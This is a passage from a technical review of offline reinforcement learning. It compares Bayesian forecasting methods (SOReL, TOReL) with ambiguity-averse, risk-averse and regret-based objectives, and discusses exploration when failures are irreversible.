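The PIL depends on the true environment, so SOReL can only estimate it. It does this from the models' prediction errors on the offline data, which show how accurate the models are only where there are records. In the two-armed bandit, suppose the models' estimates of the mean reward have a standard deviation of 0.03 for the recorded arm and are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the unseen arm, whose true mean reward is 0.9. If σ is 0.5, the PIL is about 0.002 for a policy that pulls the recorded arm and 0.49 for one that pulls the unseen arm. Prediction errors on the dataset can be used to estimate only the first figure, because the dataset has no records of the unseen arm.

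Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that value estimates are biased when coverage is limited, and say that the policy then needs a pessimistic prior or a penalty to stay near the data. They argue that the user can detect this problem from the variance between models. This works if the models' predictions differ for unfamiliar actions, but not if the models share an error. A stricter check would hold out a region of the data, such as every trip through one district, and test whether the spread of the models' predictions there covers the recorded results.

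The median return is another questionable choice. Fellows and colleagues prefer it because a few extreme models cannot distort it, but the Bayesian objective is a mean. If the side street has a 51% chance of being clear, its median return is 10 and its mean is 5.1. Choosing by the median would favour the side street, although the main road's certain 6 is better on average. Fellows and colleagues note that users can choose the mean or a lower quantile instead.

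SOReL also evaluates each policy in the same ensemble used to train it. This would be harmless if the posterior were correct, but a policy can learn to exploit the errors of a finite set of models, and evaluating it in those same models cannot reveal the problem.

### SOReL's forecasts

Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on two simple control tasks and on versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with three training runs each. They collected the data themselves to ensure broad coverage. They explain that the dataset must include poor, medium and expert behaviour when there is no informative prior. They say methods designed for the standard benchmarks, which have narrower data, can outperform SOReL on those benchmarks.

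As the datasets grew, the median forecast followed the true return closely, and the true return lay within the predicted range whenever the two parts of the PIL were in balance. On small HalfCheetah datasets the two parts were out of balance, which correctly indicated that the forecasts were unreliable. On Hopper the parts were in balance, but the predicted range stayed wide. On part of the HalfCheetah data, SOReL's policy achieved almost 1.5 times the return of the best policy that collected the data.

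Fellows and colleagues compared these forecasts with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which estimates a given policy's value by training a Q-function on the dataset. For HalfCheetah, SOReL's average error was 120 and FQE's was 470, counting only dataset sizes at which the PIL was in balance. For Hopper, SOReL's was 70 and FQE's was 550. FQE handles only policies without memory, so they cleared SOReL's memory at every step for this comparison. The errors therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for policies that adapt.

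The forecasts also ranked policy-learning settings well, with a correlation with the true return of 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.70 on Hopper. To save computation, Fellows and colleagues kept the model and ensemble settings fixed in these experiments, and tuned the policy-learning settings on only one run and one dataset size. The results support choosing a policy by its predicted return, but they do not test the first step of the procedure.

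### TOReL and other algorithms

TOReL applies the same idea to algorithms that are not Bayesian. For a model-free method such as IQL, it trains a separate ensemble of world models and uses them only to compare settings. The predicted return doesn't have to be accurate, as long as better settings get higher predictions. A conservative method could use this to set the strength of its pessimism.

Fellows and colleagues tested TOReL on 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset. They counted a correlation between predicted and true returns as strong if it was above 0.5 and statistically significant.

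| Algorithm | Strong positive correlation | Range of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 7 of 8 | 0.30 to 0.98 |
| MOReL | 5 of 6 | −0.53 to 0.99 |
| MOPO | 4 of 6 | −0.68 to 1.00 |
| IQL | 2 of 8 | 0.00 to 0.70 |

Fellows and colleagues also compared TOReL with FQE and three other methods that estimate a policy's value from recorded data, using five D4RL datasets. The settings TOReL chose for IQL and ReBRAC matched or beat the best settings found by any of these methods. A method that tunes by trying policies in the environment needed 16,000 environment steps to match TOReL's results for ReBRAC on HalfCheetah, 36,000 on Hopper, 7,700 on Adroit's pen task and 5,000 on its hammer task. On Walker2d, it did not match TOReL within the steps allowed. These experiments required about 2,000 training runs, so Fellows and colleagues did not repeat each one to measure how much the results vary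 by chance.

Despite the success on average, there were some serious failures. For MOReL on walker2d-medium-replay, the correlation between predicted and true returns was −0.53 and statistically significant, so settings with higher predicted returns tended to do worse in the true environment. A user with only the dataset could not compute this correlation and would have no direct way to tell that the ranking was misleading.

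## When the worst case should count for more than the average

Two designers could agree on every probability in a posterior and still choose different policies, because one may want the highest average return while the other wants protection against the worst environments. A more accurate posterior would not resolve this difference in goals. Economists study the question as ambiguity, which means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

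### Attitudes to unknown probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather win $100 if a drawn ball is red than if it is black. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow" for the same prize. No single probability for black explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if that probability is below 1/3 and the second only if it is above 1/3. In both cases, people choose the bet with known odds.

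Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), explained such choices with a set of probability distributions. The chooser works out an option's expected value under every distribution in the set and judges the option by the lowest. If the urn could hold any number of black balls from 0 to 60, a bet on black is worth $0 in the worst case and a bet on red is worth $33. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $67, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth $33. The conservative objective in offline reinforcement learning has the same form, with the uncertainty set in place of the set of distributions.

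People who choose in this way are ambiguity-averse. Ni and colleagues describe the Bayesian objective as ambiguity-neutral, because it treats a probability that comes from ignorance like one that comes from a fair coin. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), connected the two attitudes. In the notation of offline learning, their chooser maximises

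$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid D)}\big[\varphi\big(J(\pi, m)\big)\big]$$

If φ is a straight line, this is the Bayesian objective. If φ flattens out at high returns, bad environments count for more. With φ(*x*) = −exp(−θ*x*), the objective has the same form as the softened worst-case problem behind uncertainty penalties, with θ in place of 1/*c*. It is again roughly the average minus a variance penalty, but the variance is now between environments, so the penalty is for uncertainty about which environment is the true one, not for randomness within an environment, such as a slot machine's payouts. In the city example, the driver switches to the main road once θ exceeds about 0.19. As θ grows, a policy's value approaches its worst case.

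### The case for each attitude

Neutrality keeps an agent's plans consistent over time. Someone who judges bets on Ellsberg's urn by their worst case chooses "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Suppose a referee then announces that the drawn ball is not yellow. The choice is now between black and red, and red has the better worst case, so this person wants to switch. But a yellow ball would have won either way, so planning to switch amounts to choosing "red or yellow" at the start, which the person rejected. An agent that maximises an average under one posterior, updated by Bayes' rule, never reverses its plans like this. This consistency matters for a policy that makes hundreds of decisions in an episode.

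Worst-case reasoning can also prevent learning. Suppose a gambler considers every payout rate above zero possible for an untried arm. After 50 successes in 50 pulls, a rate of 1% is extremely unlikely but still possible, so the arm's worst case has not improved. To learn anything, the gambler must rule out rates that fit the evidence badly, which requires judging how likely the evidence is under each rate.

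Ambiguity aversion is easiest to justify when nobody can defend a single prior. For the gambler with 100 pulls, trying the unseen arm ten times gains an average of 10.2 if the uniform prior is right and loses an average of 4.1 if the pessimistic prior is right. A gambler who has no basis for assigning probabilities to the two priors and judges each plan by its worse average will stay with the known arm.

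A Bayesian designer can account for safety without ambiguity aversion by giving a crash a reward of −1,000, so that the average includes the harm. Bayesian averaging and ambiguity aversion lead to different choices when the size of the harm is clear but its probability isn't.

### How long the policy will be in use

Trying an unfamiliar action sacrifices some reward now but may lead to more later, so the length of deployment can matter as much as the attitude to ambiguity. The next table compares the ten-pull trial with always pulling the known arm, which gives a reward half the time.

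| Pulls available | Known arm | Trial, uniform prior | Trial, if the unseen arm pays 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60.2 | 47.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 11.1 | 7.9 |

Over 100 pulls, the trial raises the expected total by about 20%, but it loses about 6% if the unseen arm pays 0.3. Over 20 pulls, the expected gain is 11% and the loss at that same payout is 21%. A shorter trial works better over 20 pulls. If the gambler pulls the unseen arm three times and keeps it after at least two successes, the expected total is 11.7 and the loss at a payout of 0.3 is 13%. For a single pull, the two arms have the same expected reward, so only an ambiguity-averse gambler has a reason to prefer the known one.

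Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, studied this effect without a prior. Their learner starts with recorded pulls of *K* arms, then makes *T* more pulls and observes each reward. They compared the pessimistic rule, which picks the arm with the highest lower limit, with the optimistic rule, which picks the arm with the highest upper limit. The two rules have about the same worst-case regret in a single round. The pessimistic rule's worst-case regret grows in proportion to *T*, because it may never try the best arm. The optimistic rule's grows only in proportion to √*T* once *T* is large, so 100 times as many rounds lead to roughly 10 times the regret.

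The comparison changes if the aim is to avoid doing worse than the behaviour policy. Suppose all *m* records come from one arm. Up to constants and logarithms, the pessimistic rule's shortfall is at most *T*/√*m*, while the optimistic rule's can be as large as √(*KT*) when *T* is no more than *Km*. Pessimism therefore has the better guarantee when the deployment is short compared with the dataset. If the records are spread evenly over the arms, the optimistic rule's guarantees are at least as good on both measures for any deployment length.

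Sentenac and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 arms, ten with 200 recorded pulls each and ten with none. When the recorded arms yielded a reward of 0.5 and the others 0.25, the pessimistic rule performed best over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. When one unrecorded arm yielded 0.75, the pessimistic rule still performed best over 200 rounds, but the optimistic rule was clearly better over 2,000.

The OTO algorithm switches between the optimistic and pessimistic rules using an exploration budget. To calculate the budget before each round, it adds up the rewards its exploratory pulls can safely be assumed to have earned, compares the total with a benchmark slightly below the pessimistic rule's guaranteed reward, and adds a small allowance for every cautious round, past or still to come. OTO makes the optimistic choice if the budget is positive and the pessimistic choice otherwise.

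For example, suppose the known arm guarantees a reward of 0.5, the allowance is 0.05 per round, and exploratory pulls count as zero reward until the evidence improves. OTO can make about 10 exploratory pulls in 100 rounds, but only about 2 in 20. Good results add to the budget, so exploration can continue. When the length of deployment is unknown, OTO starts with a short estimate and doubles it each time deployment outlasts it.

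The parameter α sets the size of the allowance. At zero, OTO is the pessimistic rule, and at high values it resembles the optimistic one. If the number of rounds is known, OTO's shortfall per round against the behaviour policy is guaranteed to be at most 1 + α times the uncertainty in that policy's value. The bound on its regret against the best arm is roughly the optimistic rule's plus a term proportional to 1/α. In a test on records of clicks on mobile adverts, where each arm was a model for choosing adverts, OTO performed nearly as well as the better of the two rules over both 3,000 and 300,000 rounds. These results cover bandits, where a bad choice reduces only one reward and leaves the next decision unchanged.

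### Objectives between the average and the worst case

A designer can also keep the posterior and give more weight to its bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case. If α = 0.5, the worst half of the driver's side-street trips are the 20% that are blocked and return 0, plus another 30% that return 10. The CVaR is therefore 3/0.5 = 6, the same as the main road. A driver with a lower α takes the main road.

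Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, applied CVaR to an agent that updates its beliefs as it acts, showing that caution is compatible with learning during deployment. They proved that the CVaR of the return equals the expected return against an adversary who can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. The adversary can divide this power between making bad environments more likely and making bad luck more likely within each environment.

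In one of their tests, a car has to navigate without knowing how long different types of road take to drive. The next table shows average results over 2,000 episodes, with each environment drawn from the prior. The agent that maximises average return uses BAMCP, the tree search of Guez and colleagues.

| What the agent maximises | Average return | Worst 20% | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
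| Average of the worst 20% | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Average of the worst 3% | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

Protecting the worst 3% of trips reduced the average return by about 41%. The reduction was larger in a betting game with favourable but uncertain odds. The agent that protected the worst 3% finished with about 10 units of money, the amount it started with, while the agent that maximised the average finished with 59.4.

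In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) used risk aversion in place of a separate uncertainty penalty. Their algorithm, 1R2R, keeps the posterior fixed and trains a static policy. At each imagined step, it draws several possible next states from an ensemble of models and makes those with low values more likely. Applying the risk measure at each step avoids the plan reversals that can occur when it is applied to the whole episode. If random noise in the next state has standard deviation σ_A and the models' predictions have standard deviation σ_E, the reduction in value is proportional to √(σ_A² + σ_E²). Unlike the smooth model of ambiguity, 1R2R therefore also penalises an action whose randomness is fully understood.

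On a currency-exchange task with a random exchange rate, risk aversion lowered 1R2R's average score from 99.7 to 78.8 but raised its average in the worst 10% of runs from 31.4 to 64.0. On a simulated HIV treatment task, risk aversion improved both figures, from 56.7 to 73.5 overall and from 41.2 to 53.9 in the worst 10%. On several D4RL datasets, training diverged without risk aversion. 1R2R uses short rollouts, so part of the benefit probably comes from controlling overestimated values. A high score for a risk-averse algorithm therefore does not show that its users should be risk-averse.

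*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) adjusts pessimism by sampling. At each imagined step, the method draws *N* models from the posterior, ranks them by the value of what follows, and uses the *k*-th worst. With *N* = *k* = 1, this is ordinary sampling from the posterior. With very large *N* and a fixed ratio of *k* to *N*, it becomes a worst-case problem that ignores a fixed share of the worst models. In the city example with *N* = 10, the side street is worth about 3.8 at *k* = 2 and 6.8 at *k* = 3, so raising *k* from 2 to 3 reverses the driver's choice.

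With *N* = 10 and *k* = 2 throughout, the method averaged 88.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 85.2 for EDAC with settings tuned for each task. The best *k* still varied by dataset. Raising it from 2 to 3 increased the score on walker2d-medium from 94.2 to 105.1 but lowered it on hopper-medium from 106.8 to 90.8. Guo and colleagues did not include *N* = *k* = 1 in this comparison, so it provides little evidence on whether some pessimism is better than none.

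The degree of pessimism can also change during deployment. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a Q-network that takes a confidence setting δ as an extra input. Its output is meant to be a lower bound on the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, so a smaller δ means more pessimism. As the agent acts, it adjusts δ based on which settings give values consistent with the rewards it receives.

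The tests used 17 Atari games, with scores scaled so that a standard DQN agent scores 100. On a dataset from early in an agent's training, when it played poorly, the adaptive version scored 77.8 and a version with fixed δ scored 64.7, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. On two datasets sampled from the whole of training, the gains were only about 3 and 4 points, and the intervals overlapped. The agent learns only how cautious to be, not which environment it is in, but that may be enough to correct a badly chosen penalty.

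### Caution about missing a better action

The objectives above guard against low returns, but a designer might instead worry about regret. The expected return of the best action doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising average return under the posterior also minimises average regret. In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024) use a stricter criterion, seeking the smallest regret bound that holds with posterior probability of at least 1 − δ.

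They argue that rules based on lower confidence limits are inherently unsuited to this goal. As on the two-armed machine, avoiding an uncertain arm leads to large regret if that arm is good. In their example, the first arm has a known reward of 0, while each of the others has a posterior mean of βσ and a standard deviation of σ. A rule that subtracts β standard deviations from the mean gives every arm a score of 0, so it picks the first arm if ties go to that arm. They prove that once β is above a modest threshold, this choice has higher regret than taking the arm with the highest posterior mean.

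Some published penalties are far above that threshold. FlatOPO, an earlier Bayesian method, sets β to √(5*d* log(1/δ)), where *d* is the number of features that describe the arms. For *d* = 5 and δ = 0.1, β is about 7.6. The rule would then reject an arm whose mean was seven standard deviations above the known arm's reward, even though that arm has about a one in a trillion chance of being worse.

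BRMOB, the algorithm of Petrik and colleagues, directly minimises upper bounds on the regret and can hedge by dividing its choices among several arms. In simulations it had lower regret than FlatOPO and generally beat the other methods, although it did less well on problems with many more arms than features. Choosing the arm with the highest posterior mean also beat FlatOPO, and no tested value of β reversed this.

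Despite this result, Petrik and colleagues agree that lower-limit rules suit a designer who wants a reward level that the policy will reach with high probability. For a normally distributed posterior and δ = 0.1, that level is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations, which is itself a lower-limit rule. A hospital that must meet a minimum standard has a reason to use such a rule, but an advertiser who mainly fears missing a better advert does not.

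### Training a policy that will go on learning

In their September 2026 position paper, Ni and colleagues argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting point that can still learn. The policy may later learn by using the episode's history, planning with new observations, or updating its parameters temporarily or permanently. They distinguish this from ordinary offline-to-online training, where the offline stage mainly supplies a good initial policy.

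A policy that gives an unfamiliar action a probability of 0.01% has about a 1% chance of trying it in 100 attempts. If the probability is 5%, the chance is over 99%. Ni and colleagues cite evidence from language models that later reinforcement learning often reweights behaviours the model already had, so an action that offline training has nearly eliminated may be hard to recover. They add that even a well-recorded action may stop being the best if the deployment environment differs from the one that produced the data.

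The position paper reports no new experiments, but the Atari experiments of Hong and colleagues give its argument some support. They trained agents on 1% of the data and then let them learn online. CQL's score on Asterix rose from 18.6 to 52.7, while their own agent, which used upper limits on value to explore, rose from 25.9 to 159.5. Across five games, CQL often improved least. But an Atari agent can lose thousands of games without harm, so the test favours exploration.

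Ni and colleagues acknowledge that conservatism suits the safety requirements of high-stakes uses and accept that adaptive policies may need a moderate amount of it. They disagree with making it the default for policies that will keep learning.

### When a failed trial cannot be undone

Exploration is valuable because the agent can use what it learns, and an irreversible failure removes that benefit. Suppose the first failed pull of the unseen arm breaks the slot machine, so that every later pull pays nothing. Under a uniform prior, trying the arm even once lowers the expected total over 100 pulls from 50 to about 25, and the ten-pull plan lowers it to 4.2. A Bayesian gambler who knows this rule never tries the arm, so maximizing the average and guarding against the worst case lead to the same policy here.

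The decision is harder when the gambler doesn't know whether failures break the machine. The ten-pull trial gains 10.2 if they don't and loses 45.8 if they do, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of breakage is below about 18%. If a breakage also costs 10,000, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. The gambler cannot tell from a dataset with no pulls of the arm whether the probability is above or below that. An ensemble would not help much either, because if the posterior gives breakage a probability of 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 independent draws would include it.

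Taking the worst case over the same 100 models would also miss the danger. Keeping to recorded actions would avoid it, even if nobody had anticipated it. This is the strongest argument for a fixed, conservative policy in medicine or industrial control. Staff can also test a fixed policy more thoroughly before deployment, because its choice in a given state doesn't depend on earlier events.

The people harmed by a trial may also not be the ones who benefit from it. A patient who receives an inferior treatment may gain nothing from what doctors learn for the next patient, whereas a gambler who loses a pull recovers the loss later. An average over patients doesn't show who is harmed and who benefits, which is a reason to limit exploration even when the posterior is accurate.

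Hong and colleagues propose a rule that allows some exploration within a safety limit. The agent considers only actions whose lower limit is at least a set fraction of the best lower limit, and takes the one with the highest upper limit. On the slot machine with 1,000 pulls of arm A and 10 of arm B, the lower limits are 0.46 for A and 0.21 for B. The agent tries B if the fraction is 0.4, but not if it is 0.5. An arm with no recorded pulls has a lower limit of zero, so the agent never tries it at any positive fraction.
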